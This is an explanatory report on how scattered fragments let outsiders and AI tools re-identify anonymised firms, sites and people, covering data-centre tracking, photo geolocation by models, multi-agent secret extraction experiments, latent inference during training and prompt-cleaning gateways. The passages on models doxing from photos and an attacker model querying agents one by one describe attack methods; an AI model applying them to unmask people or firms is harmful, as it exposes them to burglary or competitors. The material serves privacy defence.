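### How outsiders identify data centres

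The best evidence that outsiders recover such links comes from data centres. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched a public database of 13 large American sites, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and other public sources to estimate each site's owner, power capacity, cost and construction schedule.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a case much like the engineering firm's. Epoch read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so it searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana that Epoch had already identified. Amazon's habit of reusing a design thus worked like the "Client 7" label in a portfolio. However, Epoch already knew the company and the county, and had only to find the site.

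In another case, Epoch's staff were searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data centre and also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. An investigator who knows what each company's buildings look like can match a building to a company without looking for that company in particular.

When satellite images aren't enough, Epoch's staff use AI tools to search for documents, which often provide a more precise address. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner. Suppliers also disclose details. The construction company Mortenson discussed its part in building Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and the data-centre developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, in a report on its environmental and social impact.

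From the outside of a building, Epoch can also estimate how much computing goes on inside. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. The group measures fans and cooling units in the images and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity supplied to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit stated the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

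Few of the estimates are that close. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, the method gave between 77 and 118 per cent of it, after the group had tuned the model on some of the same data. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the formula for cooling towers gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the equipment was of a different type.

A recovered link leads to further inferences. Epoch often can't see what chips a building contains, but once it knows the owner and the opening date, it can guess from what that company was buying at the time. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes two particular generations of Google's own chips. Fans can also show whether a building is running, because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments and a moving fan leaves a coloured smear. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* listed a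 Huawei building in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because of such smears. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the whole site's IT power at 170 megawatts and names the probable chips.

The link between a client and a site has proved harder to recover. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from the owners of data centres, and Epoch says the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. It sometimes doesn't know who uses a building or how much of it they use, even when everything else about the site is clear. Renting computers inside an existing building changes nothing on the roof and requires no new permit. This suggests that a publisher can hide a contract more easily than a large object outdoors.

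### How much of this can AI do?

Epoch's staff still do much of the work by hand, but they have tested how well models could replace them. They grade each piece of work against the requirements they would set for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a second round in November, in which again none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. However, two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

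The result covers the analysis of a site whose address is already known. It doesn't show that a model can work out the address, or whose site it is, from an unlabelled drawing. But a publisher who assumed that a rival would need a specialist to interpret the cooling plant can no longer rely on the specialist's fee as a deterrent.

Information about data centres also has a market, which information about pumps and cold stores seems to lack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research company SemiAnalysis sells businesses a model of data-centre activity based partly on satellite images. Investors and competitors will pay for this because single sites cost billions of dollars.

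Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. Its first 13 sites had covered about 15 per cent. Coverage is only loosely comparable to the recall of an attack, since Epoch gives priority to large sites and doesn't try to find everything. It acknowledges that some data centres will be too obscure to attract news or rumours, and that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. A cold store uses a small fraction of that power. The engineering firm's clients therefore still have some practical obscurity, but they have it because nobody cares enough to look, and they would lose it if a cheap agent looked at everyone.

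### Photographs

A firm that has deleted the address from its drawings may still reveal the site by publishing a photograph of the finished plant. Phones often store coordinates in the image file, but software can easily remove them. Road markings, vegetation, utility poles and fence styles also help narrow down the location, and they are harder to remove from the picture.

In *Doxing via the Lens* (April 2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model where fifty photographs had been taken. The photographs showed people together with private surroundings, such as houses and front gardens. The model's answer was within one mile in 60 per cent of cases. Street layouts and front gardens were among the most useful clues, and covering such features reduced its accuracy. Two months later the investigative group Bellingcat tested twenty models on a set of 25 photographs, and some of OpenAI's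 models did better than Google Lens, the image search tool that investigators commonly use.

Both tests were small and used ordinary outdoor scenes, and the models are now more than a year old. A close-up of a compressor in a windowless plant room contains far fewer clues, and no comparable test appears to cover industrial interiors. But the attacker in the engineering firm's case doesn't need an exact position. If six clients could have commissioned the plant and only one has premises within a mile of the estimated position, the estimate is enough to identify both the client and the building.

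The same reasoning applies to satellite images. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal but giving his own views, Thomas Mulligan points out that anybody can order a commercial satellite photograph of a place at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. That is sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. If the firm's drawing shows eleven units in an L-shape and the job advertisement gives the town, an investigator could look for that shape on the town's roofs. Nobody has published such a match for an anonymous drawing, but Epoch did something similar with the Amazon buildings.

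### The Strava heat map

Withholding names can also fail to hide a site even when nobody is identified. In November 2017 Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of about a billion activities. The map showed brighter lines where more people had exercised, without showing individual users or journeys. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that some of these lines traced the outlines and internal roads of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan.

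A soldier's run in London disappears among thousands of others, but in a desert where hardly anyone else used the app, almost every line came from soldiers, so their routes stood out on the dark map. That August the US Defense Department banned deployed personnel from using the location features of their devices in operational areas.

This was a case of accumulation. Several hundred anonymous runs around a field reveal a fence, a main road and how busy the place is, though a single run reveals almost nothing. The map kept the link between runners and routes hidden, as Strava intended, but it exposed the link between a place and its function, which the runners had probably never thought of as part of their data. The engineering firm would take the same risk by publishing a map of its maintenance visits without client names. In a city the dots would mean little, but a lone dot in open country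 with a visit every month would show that something there needs a lot of cooling.

Mulligan explains why a single exposed link can change the meaning of many harmless facts. He argues that AI lets security services search enormous amounts of mostly innocuous data for signs of spying, so cover, the concealment of an officer's employer, will matter more. A service can't investigate everyone who drops a paper cup, but once it suspects someone of being an intelligence officer, it can investigate every cup that person drops. Mulligan gives no measurements to support this argument, but it fits the engineering firm well. Once a reader has matched one "Client 7" drawing to a supermarket chain, the other drawings with that label reveal information about that chain too.

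### Anonymous companies in Swiss court rulings

Court decisions provide a rare test of anonymity for organisations as well as people. Swiss courts publish rulings without the parties' names, and the parties are often companies. In 2019 Kerstin Vokinger and Urs Mühlematter of the University of Zurich linked anonymous rulings about the prices of medicines with public data on those medicines. They re-identified 84 per cent of the rulings they examined through database matching, without a modern language model. The rulings left out the company's name but had to discuss the medicine, its price and the dates, which also appeared in the public data.

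Language models at first did much worse. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2024), a study done with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, tested whether models could name the parties in the court's decisions. Even the best models struggled, although they did well on Wikipedia articles about famous people with the names removed. The study concluded that re-identifying people in rulings with language models was not yet feasible but might become so. The models dated from about 2023 and relied mostly on information memorised in training, which included far more about celebrities than about the parties to a Swiss tax dispute.

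The two studies are consistent. Identifying an obscure party requires looking it up in a register, and the 2019 researchers had chosen a field with good registers. Since web search helped the models in AgentDoxx, agents with search would probably also be better at identifying the parties in court rulings, especially companies, but that is an inference from experiments on identifying people.

### From people to firms

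No controlled experiment appears to have tested the engineering firm's case, in which an attacker starts with an anonymous design and tries to name the client and the site. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, because planning registers already pair drawings with applicants and addresses. Researchers could remove these details, give the drawings to an agent and check its answers. Until someone does this, any percentage given for how often such an attack would succeed is a guess.

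Some findings about identifying people should also apply to companies, because they follow from arithmetic. Each fragment of information narrows the list of possible companies, and that list is usually shorter than a list of possible people. If only ten companies build a certain kind of plant, identifying the right one takes 3.3 bits of information, compared with 28.3 bits for one American. Few firms could have made or commissioned an unusual design, and an expert may recognise whose it is at a glance.

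Masking will probably fail for designs too, because the identifying information in a design is mostly technical and is often the part the firm wants to show.

Official records make firms more exposed than people in one respect. A person can write little online and avoid opening a second account, but a company must register, file accounts and apply for permits, and regulators publish much of this. In a country with open planning registers, a large new building nearly always has a matching record, although the applicant may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

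Reusing a building design can expose the client while helping to hide the site. Amazon's standard building made it easier to tell who owned the Mississippi site. But if a supermarket chain has fifty identical cold stores, a drawing that reveals the chain still leaves fifty possible sites, or 5.6 bits of uncertainty. Standard designs therefore help a firm that is mainly concerned about burglary, but hurt one that has promised to keep its client secret. There is no good parallel for individuals, because a person's circumstances are rarely duplicated in this way.

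The success rates do not transfer. The line Lermen and colleagues fitted would predict 84 per cent recall among forty candidates, but they fitted it to pools of at least a thousand programmers with long comment histories. A single drawing holds much less text than a year of comments, and models may read it less well. A careful client, unlike the people in those tests, may also never have published the link. Recovery then depends on whether a supplier, an official or an employee has published it. This varies from one building to the next, and the firm can check only by searching for the link.

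## What if an organisation's own AI tools can see every fragment?

The engineering firm's public releases don't show which client, site and design belong together, but its own files contain all three. The sales team keeps the client list, the maintenance team the site files and the designers the drawings. Suppose the firm installs an assistant, a language model that searches these files to answer staff questions. A junior estimator pricing a new job asks it for past projects that resemble a drawing. The assistant finds the drawing's project number in a maintenance schedule and again on an invoice, and replies with the client's name and the building's address.

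The assistant may have opened files that the estimator had no right to see. That is an ordinary permissions mistake, and the firm can correct it by limiting the assistant to files that the person asking could open. But the estimator may have had the right to open all three. The firm's software checks permissions one file at a time, and every check was correct. Nobody had decided whether an estimator should know which client owns which building, because the firm was relying on practical obscurity among its own staff, few of whom would have spent an afternoon matching project numbers.

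An AI assistant that can see every fragment raises a problem Ashby and colleagues studied in 1996, in which an authorised user deduces more than the authorisation covers. The assistant can make the deduction itself, even if the user doesn't want the answer. Ko and colleagues found this when agents linked records during ordinary business analysis.

Organisations have traditionally divided information into compartments that only certain people may enter. The firm could bar estimators from the invoices, and the assistant would lose the client's name. The town in the maintenance schedule and the cooling load in the drawing might still be enough, as they were for the reader of the trade magazine. Each new barrier also makes the assistant less useful, since much of its value comes from finding connections between departments.

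### Separate agents for separate files

The firm could instead give each department its own assistant, so that none can see every fragment. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this arrangement in 119 invented scenarios, where each agent held a table that was harmless by itself. In one example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all of them learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart. The published examples concern customers and employees, not clients and buildings, but the structure is the same.

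Patil and colleagues write the secret as *s** = *g*(*S*), where *S* is everything the asker knows and *g* is the reasoning that combines it. *S* starts with background knowledge and grows with each reply. An agent that considers only its own table can't tell how close the asker is to the secret, or which reply will let the asker infer it.

The attacker was a language model, Qwen3-32B, which questioned the agents one at a time. Patil and colleagues gave it a correct plan in advance, so the results measure how well the agents protect their information, not whether an attacker could work out which agents to ask. A real attacker without a plan would do worse, though an employee of the firm would know roughly what each department's assistant covers. Each sensitive scenario had a harmless counterpart in which a legitimate user needed to combine information from several agents.

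In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker learned nothing about the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the user got the right answer.

| What each agent did | Qwen3-32B agents | Gemini 2.5 Pro agents | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered only its own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
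| Also had a list of sensitive combinations and its own past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimated what the asker already knew | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Voted several times and refused if any vote was a refusal | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared its history with the other agents, any of which could veto a reply | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

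In the first row, the two figures for Qwen3-32B add up to 100, as do those for Gemini. These agents gave away secrets exactly as often as they helped with harmless questions, so they were not distinguishing between the two. The 31 and 34 per cent of secrets that stayed safe probably did so mostly because the attacker got lost, since about the same share of harmless tasks failed. Only GPT-5 offered real protection without help.

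Giving the agents a list of dangerous combinations and a record of their own past queries hardly helped the two weaker models, but it raised GPT-5 to 92.1 per cent. Asking an agent to estimate what the other party already knew worked with every model, but it led Qwen3-32B and Gemini to refuse so many reasonable requests that their success on the harmless tasks fell by 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

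Sharing histories avoided this problem. With all three models, users completed slightly more harmless tasks than with no defence, although a difference of a few points on 119 scenarios could be chance. Patil and colleagues attribute the result to combining several agents' judgements. It probably also helps that an agent with a record of what somebody has asked doesn't have to assume the worst.

Even with the shared history, between 10 and 14 per cent of the secrets leaked at least in part. The experiment had only one attacker, whose queries all went into the same record. If an estimator asks one question and a colleague asks the next, a record kept for each person would not connect the two questions.

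### Training a model on the files

The firm might also train a model on its documents so that the model can answer questions about the business without looking anything up. Permissions on individual files then no longer protect their contents, because what the model has learned is spread through its parameters and every user gets the same model. Before training, the firm could delete every sentence that names the client for a design, but the model might still be able to infer the client from the remaining documents.

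Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can sometimes work out a fact from fragments spread across its training documents. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between well-known cities and a place called, for example, "City 50337", which was really Paris. No single document identified Paris, but a few together did. One distance places the city on a circle around a known one, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually settles which is right. To make the task harder, the researchers added errors to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one.

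They trained ten copies of the model on about 5,000 statements for each of five unnamed cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also answer questions that depended on the name, giving a 57 per cent probability to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the same evaluations. Without training on the statements, GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of them in its prompt and had to answer without reasoning step by step. The models had therefore combined the statements during training, where no one could read the process.

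The label "City 50337" had the same effect as "Client 7" in the engineering firm's portfolio, because it showed that thousands of statements were about one place. In another task, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of two unlabelled mathematical functions. The models still identified the functions more often than chance, but performed poorly. Consistent labels may therefore make this kind of inference easier, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

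Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and doubted that the models of the time would show it in situations that mattered for safety. Paris is also easier for a model to identify than a client's cold store, because the model has read about Paris many thousands of times. Assistants can now open files and combine fragments through explicit reasoning, which makes the ability less necessary. Later evidence is harder to interpret, since the models that named speakers in AgentDoxx without searching may have remembered pages that stated the link. No comparable experiment appears to have used a company's own documents. A cautious firm would still leave protected projects out of the training data and let the model look them up, because the firm can check permissions on a file but not on something the model has learned.

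### Cleaning prompts before they leave

Many firms use an outside company's model, so each question also discloses something to that company. The provider may agree by contract to delete the prompts, but a court can override that agreement. Litigation has already forced OpenAI to suspend its normal deletion of logs.

*Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) proposes a gateway, a model inside the organisation that rewrites each prompt before it goes out. The gateway's standard comes from the UK data protection regulator's test, which imagines a competent person trying to identify somebody using the internet, public records and AI tools. The paper's codebook turns European data protection law and German trade secrets law into written rules that a model can follow and an auditor can read.

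The gateway first removes sensitive details that the question doesn't need. It replaces names and confidential details with invented ones, so that "Project Titan" becomes "Project Atlas", and makes other details vaguer, so that the University of Oxford becomes "a leading UK university". If fewer than five real people or things would still fit the description, it deletes the detail. Finally, it checks whether the remaining details in the rewritten prompt could together identify somebody. The threshold of five is based on k-anonymity, but the model estimates the number from its general knowledge, without counting or searching.

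Grötzner and Tippe tested the gateway on 127 prompts and compared it with Presidio. Human reviewers judged whether the outside model's answers were still useful.

| | Gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifiers removed, when stated outright | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets removed, when stated outright | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Trade secrets removed, when only the context revealed them | 89.9% | 3.1% |
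| Prompts for which the answer became largely useless | 18.1% | 22.0% |

Presidio was easy to beat on trade secrets because it has no category for internal project names. The model that cleaned the prompts also helped judge whether anything sensitive remained, but a human expert annotated the whole test set and another reviewed the disagreements.

The gateway used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of a model that a firm would run itself. Grötzner and Tippe had tried three small models on an ordinary graphics card, but these agreed with the reference judgements no better than chance when spotting health and similar details that were only implied. The results therefore apply to a firm that can run a model as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own machines. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 may now be good enough, but they need far more expensive hardware.

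Grötzner and Tippe found a correlation of 0.985 between how much the gateway reasoned and how long it took, which is expected because a model that writes more takes longer. They also cite this figure as evidence that the gateway's success rises with the length of its reasoning, but their measurements don't support that. Difficult prompts did lead to about twice as much reasoning as ordinary ones, and the small models' failure suggests that the task requires some skill at inference. But neither finding shows that the same model would remove more secrets if it reasoned for longer. The reasoning does make the gateway slow, averaging 14 seconds per prompt compared with 0.03 for Presidio. Each prompt cost about two cents.

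One of their successful examples also shows what the gateway is not designed to hide. A prompt mentioned a project called "OnionAnatomy" along with two networks for anonymous browsing. The gateway inferred that the project concerned media files from the dark web and renamed it "DarknetMediaAnalysis". Nobody could now search for the project by name, but the new name describes its subject more plainly than the old one did. Grötzner and Tippe accept this kind of disclosure because their method is a form of decontextualization, which is meant to cut the link between a fact and an identity while leaving the fact visible.

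### When the technical detail is the clue

In one test, a user asked for help activating a program called PhotoMaster Pro X, which had displayed the error code ACT_005. The gateway treated the program's name as confidential and changed it to "ImageEditor Ultimate". The outside model could not interpret the code without the right program name, so it gave generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe call this the semantic coupling limit. When an answer depends on two details that belong together, hiding one makes the other useless. The problem was worst in the 25 invented prompts that contained many identifiers, where the gateway ruined 28 per cent of the answers and Presidio 16 per cent.

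This limit is more awkward for the engineering firm. Suppose an engineer asks an outside model why the ammonia compressors in a 40,000-pallet store shut down whenever all fourteen blast freezers defrost together. The question includes no names, but very few buildings fit it, and the supermarket chain's planning application may describe the one that does. If the gateway changed the details to "a large cold store" with "several freezers", the engineer would get a textbook answer, because the cause of the fault probably lies in the numbers it removed. In the PhotoMaster case, the identifying detail was a name that the answer needed, but here the engineering details identify the building, so the firm has no name to replace.

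An engineer can sometimes disguise a problem and keep its logic, so Grötzner and Tippe's conclusion that strong privacy and high usefulness are mutually exclusive in such cases is too strong as a general rule for designs. Multiplying every heat load by 1.3 leaves a simple heat balance just as easy to check, and the engineer can divide the answer by 1.3 afterwards. No such disguise works for a question about why a particular compressor fails at a particular pressure. For those questions, Grötzner and Tippe suggest that the gateway ask the user before it removes a detail the answer may need, which leaves the decision to someone who may be in a hurry.

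The tests covered only single prompts. Even if the gateway handled each prompt well, a week of questions about the same store could reveal the building, because the provider can read them all together. Keeping the model and the files inside the firm avoids this, but the firm's curious estimator could still use the model to combine the fragments.

### What American officials may type into an AI system

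Governments have the same problem, with larger files and higher stakes. The US Information Security Oversight Office, in guidance dated 30 March (ISOO, 2026), forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The ban also covers "controlled unclassified information", which laws or policies require agencies to protect even though it is not secret. ISOO says agencies should consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing either kind on any system.

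The guidance does not mention aggregation or compilation. Its main rule covers information that already needs protection, whereas the mosaic effect begins with fragments that don't. An official can put three unclassified and uncontrolled documents into an internet-connected assistant without breaking that rule. If the assistant connects them and the connection meets the standards for classification, the system now contains classified information that it is not allowed to hold.

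ISOO also describes systems that take in public information but do not pass on what their users enter, and says these protect users' data better. They do protect against leaks to the outside, but they also place an agency's files next to the open web, which is the auxiliary information someone inside would need to connect those files.

The older rules on compilations still apply, because ISOO requires agencies to follow the whole of the executive order on classification when they use AI. In December 2026 ISOO still listed as current a 2017 notice, "Clarification of Classification by Compilation". According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, the notice sets out when a compilation of unclassified information needs a fresh classification decision. Such decisions rely on the person compiling a document being able to stop and ask. An AI assistant may produce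 a new compilation each time it answers a question, and the reader may not realise it. In a September notice on controlled unclassified information, ISOO (2026) refers to the AI guidance but adds nothing about combining fragments.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

An organisation can separate its files, restrict access by purpose, or check what the assistant is about to reveal.

| Remedy | How the estimator might still learn the link | What researchers have tested |
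|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes, so that each assistant searches one department's files | By asking each assistant in turn | Patil and colleagues: the attacker learned at least part of the secret in 66 to 69 per cent of cases with two models, and in 30 per cent with GPT-5 |
| Access that depends on the purpose of the request | By giving a false purpose, or through an honest purpose that needs too much | No direct test in these experiments |
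| Checks on the combination of answers | Through hints, or by sharing the questions with a colleague | Patil and colleagues: 86 to 90 per cent of secrets stayed safe when agents shared histories and voted |

Separate indexes are worth having because they stop an assistant from accidentally connecting files while it works on something else. They do little against a person who can use all of them. The firm could strengthen them by giving each department its own project numbers. This would remove the easiest way to match the files, though they could still be matched by dates, towns and equipment.

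Access by purpose would suit the estimator better than a ban on certain files. Pricing a job requires loads, equipment and costs but not addresses, so the assistant could supply the drawing with the project number removed. A maintenance engineer on the way to a site would get the address and the equipment list but not the contract. The closest thing to a test of this approach is the defence in which agents estimated what the asker knew and might be trying to learn. It refused many requests, which shows how hard it is to guess a purpose from the questions alone. Asking people to state their purpose might reduce these mistakes, but someone would have to decide what information each purpose requires and notice when people lie.

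The results for combined checks look better against a realistic workload. Suppose the firm's assistants receive 1,000 requests a month that draw on several departments, and ten of these would reveal a protected link. At the rates for Gemini agents with shared histories, one of the ten would succeed and about 300 of the 990 legitimate requests would fail. About 338 would fail with no defence at all, so most of the failures come from the agents' general difficulty in working together. These rates come from small invented tables, and nobody has shown that they hold for a firm's real files.

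This kind of check requires a list of sensitive combinations. People who publish personal data can seldom write one, but the engineering firm can, since its contracts record which client, site and design belong together. Before the assistant replies, a simple program could look for any two names from the same contract and withhold the answer unless the user works on that project. It would miss a reply that uses descriptions instead of names, such as "an ammonia plant for a supermarket's new store in the north-west". A language model might catch that, but models are unreliable at this, and in AgentDoxx they often described a speaker whose name they had withheld.

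## When can a withheld link not be recovered at all?

Access controls, masking and tedium make a link harder to recover, but a better model or a more patient reader can overcome them. A link is safe from every attacker only if a lot of uncertainty about it remains after the attacker has read everything the publisher released and everything else available.

Information theorists measure this with conditional entropy:

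H(*L* | *R*, *A*) = −Σ *p*(*r*, *a*) Σ *p*(*l* | *r*, *a*) log₂ *p*(*l* | *r*, *a*)

*L* is the withheld link, such as the site for which the engineering firm drew a particular plant. *R* is everything the firm has released, *A* is the auxiliary information, and the small letters stand for particular values. The term *p*(*l* | *r*, *a*) is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to site *l* after seeing release *r* and auxiliary information *a*. The first sum averages over the releases and auxiliary information that could have occurred, and the second runs over all possible sites. The result is 10 bits if 1,024 sites always remain equally likely, and 0 if the evidence always leaves only one possible site.

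The formula has no term for effort. A link can have zero entropy and still stay unknown for years because nobody does the work of recovering it, a situation known as practical obscurity.

Entropy is an average, so it can also be high when an attacker has one good guess. Suppose an attacker gives one site a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over 1,024 others. The entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely sites, yet an attacker who picks the likeliest site will be right half the time. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, used a stricter measure called min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest answer. Here it is only 1 bit. Min-entropy is the more relevant measure for a publisher who could be hurt by one lucky guess.

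### From 5,000 sites to one or two

Suppose the firm's drawing shows a cold store that could be any of 5,000 buildings in the country. The numbers are invented. The outdoor temperature the designer allowed for fits the climate at one site in eight. One building in twenty has a roof of the right span. The drawing follows a version of a safety standard that dates the plant to a year when one in ten of the buildings was built. Together these clues divide the number of possible sites by 8 × 20 × 10 = 1,600, which leaves the true site and about three others that match by chance.

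The firm then advertises for a site engineer, giving the location only as one of the country's four regions. Finally, it prints a randomly chosen project code on the drawing and uses that code nowhere else.

| Clue | Sites that fit | Wrong sites left, on average | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 4,999 | 12.3 bits |
| Climate | 1 in 8 | 625 | 9.3 bits |
| Roof span | 1 in 20 | 31 | 5.0 bits |
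| Year | 1 in 10 | 3.1 | 1.9 bits |
| Region | 1 in 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 bits |
| Random project code | All | 0.8 | 0.7 bits |

An average of 0.8 other matching sites means that the true site is the only match in about 46 per cent of cases and one of two matches in 36 per cent. The advertisement alone would have left 1,250 possible sites. The project code rules out no sites, because it fits them all equally well.

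Multiplying the shares is valid only if the clues are independent, and they often aren't. If every place with the right climate lies in the advertised region, the advertisement rules out no further sites and three wrong ones remain. If builders adopted wide roofs only in the last two of the ten years, a recent date halves the 31 wrong sites instead of removing nine tenths of them. But a wide-roofed building from an early year could match only one site in the country. So the calculation can overstate the risk for an ordinary building and understate it for an odd one. It also doesn't account for mistakes. If the advertisement was for a different job, a reader who trusts it will probably rule out the true site.

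The reader must also be able to look up the climate, roof span and year of all 5,000 buildings. If no public source gives the years, 31 wrong sites remain instead of three, even with the same drawing.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on anonymized court cases about people. The method produces a list of candidates that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 95 per cent. When the attacker's database held only basic details of each case, the median list contained all 1,268 candidates. When it held keywords from the cases, the median fell to one, although the published texts hadn't changed. Removing more details from the texts raised the median only to four, and it fell back to one when the database described the cases more fully. This attacker was very well informed, since its knowledge came from the same cases, but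 the results show that the wording of a release alone is a poor guide to its safety.

### How much a particular reader learns

Entropy describes the uncertainty over all possible answers. A publisher may care more about one reader's belief in the true one. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, defined leakage for an attacker who draws inferences from a language model's answers, and the definition works for any release:

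leakage = *p*(after) × log₂(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

Here *p* is the probability that the attacker assigns to the protected answer, before and after seeing the material. The logarithm measures how much that probability has grown. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the final probability because a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is far more dangerous than a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

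A reader who starts with 5,000 equally likely sites gives the true one a probability of 1/5,000. Leakage here is the true site's new probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Narrowing the list to four sites leaks 2.6 bits, to two 5.6 bits, and to one 12.3 bits. The logarithm alone would rise only from 10.3 to 12.3 over the last two steps, which makes them look trivial. Those steps matter most to a burglar or a competitor, so the last harmless-looking fragment can do more damage than all the earlier ones.

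Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another, also counts cases where a reader becomes sure of a wrong answer. Glukhov and colleagues exclude these cases because they aim to keep the attacker from the protected answer. This is sensible but incomplete for the engineering firm, because a burglar who is certain of the wrong building has not learned the link but will still target someone else's building.

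### Random links and links that leave traces

A design is evidence about its site only if the firm would have drawn something different for another site. Bayes' rule makes this exact for any two sites *s* and *t*:

odds of *s* against *t* after seeing the design = odds before × *p*(design | *s*) / *p*(design | *t*)

If the firm would have drawn the same plant for both, the fraction is 1 and the drawing can't help a reader choose between them. A hot climate, a wide roof or a new safety standard changes the drawing and moves the fraction away from 1.

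Suppose instead that the firm buys two identical compressors and tosses a coin to decide which of two stores gets which. Nothing about either store depends on the result. Even a reader with perfect knowledge of refrigeration could only guess which compressor went where without finding a delivery note or seeing the serial number. The firm can protect this link by keeping quiet, as long as everyone else who knows it does too.

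Few business links are as random as that. Contracts for AI companies to rent data-centre space come fairly close, because they need not change the building, but clients still choose sites for their price and location, and an outsider can use those to guess the link. The link between a cold store and its drawing is at the other extreme. Withholding it can't protect it, because the load, span and date are evidence of it. The firm would have to blur these details, which would remove what the drawing was meant to show, or use a standard design that fits many sites.

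A code protects a link only if it is random. New York City's taxi regulator tried to disguise drivers and cabs in its 2013 trip records with a hash function, which turns each licence number into a scrambled string. The same number always produces the same string, and licence numbers have a simple format, so anyone could scramble every possible number and look for matches. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) quotes an engineer's estimate that it would take less than two hours to work out who drove every trip. Random codes would have prevented this attack, but they would not have protected passengers, because the records included the exact times and places of their trips. Someone who saw a person get into a cab outside an office could find the trip and learn where it ended.

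A code can also identify someone without being reversible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). An advertising company receives no names, only a code computed from each visitor's device. Under the draft, the visitors are still identifiable because the company can recognise them from one website to the next and treat them differently. "Client 7" likewise lets a reader recognise the same client across the firm's portfolio, even if the firm chose the number at random.

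The firm must also keep the table that links its codes to real projects. In its guidelines, the EDPB gives the example of a media company that shares data which nobody can trace to individuals without information on the company's own servers. The data are anonymous for the public authority that receives them, because it obeys the law and won't break in, but not for criminals who intercept them and could also hack the servers, which have outdated security. The guidelines cover personal data, but criminals could steal the firm's project table too.

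### Why no useful release is safe against everything

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can guarantee this.

In her example, someone publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That hint reveals little by itself, but the attacker can combine it with the published averages to work out her exact height. The attack works even if she was never in the database.

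The general proof turns any useful release into a key for a coded message. Suppose the published statistics answer four yes-or-no questions with 1011, which nobody could have guessed, and somebody's secret is 0110. A helper who knows both writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1101. Someone who has only 1101 learns nothing, since every four-digit secret is equally possible, but someone who has also read the statistics can reverse the comparison and recover 0110. Dwork extends the argument to statistics that are only approximately right, so adding noise doesn't remove the problem. The proof requires the release to contain enough answers that readers could not have predicted, but a release without any would tell them nothing new.

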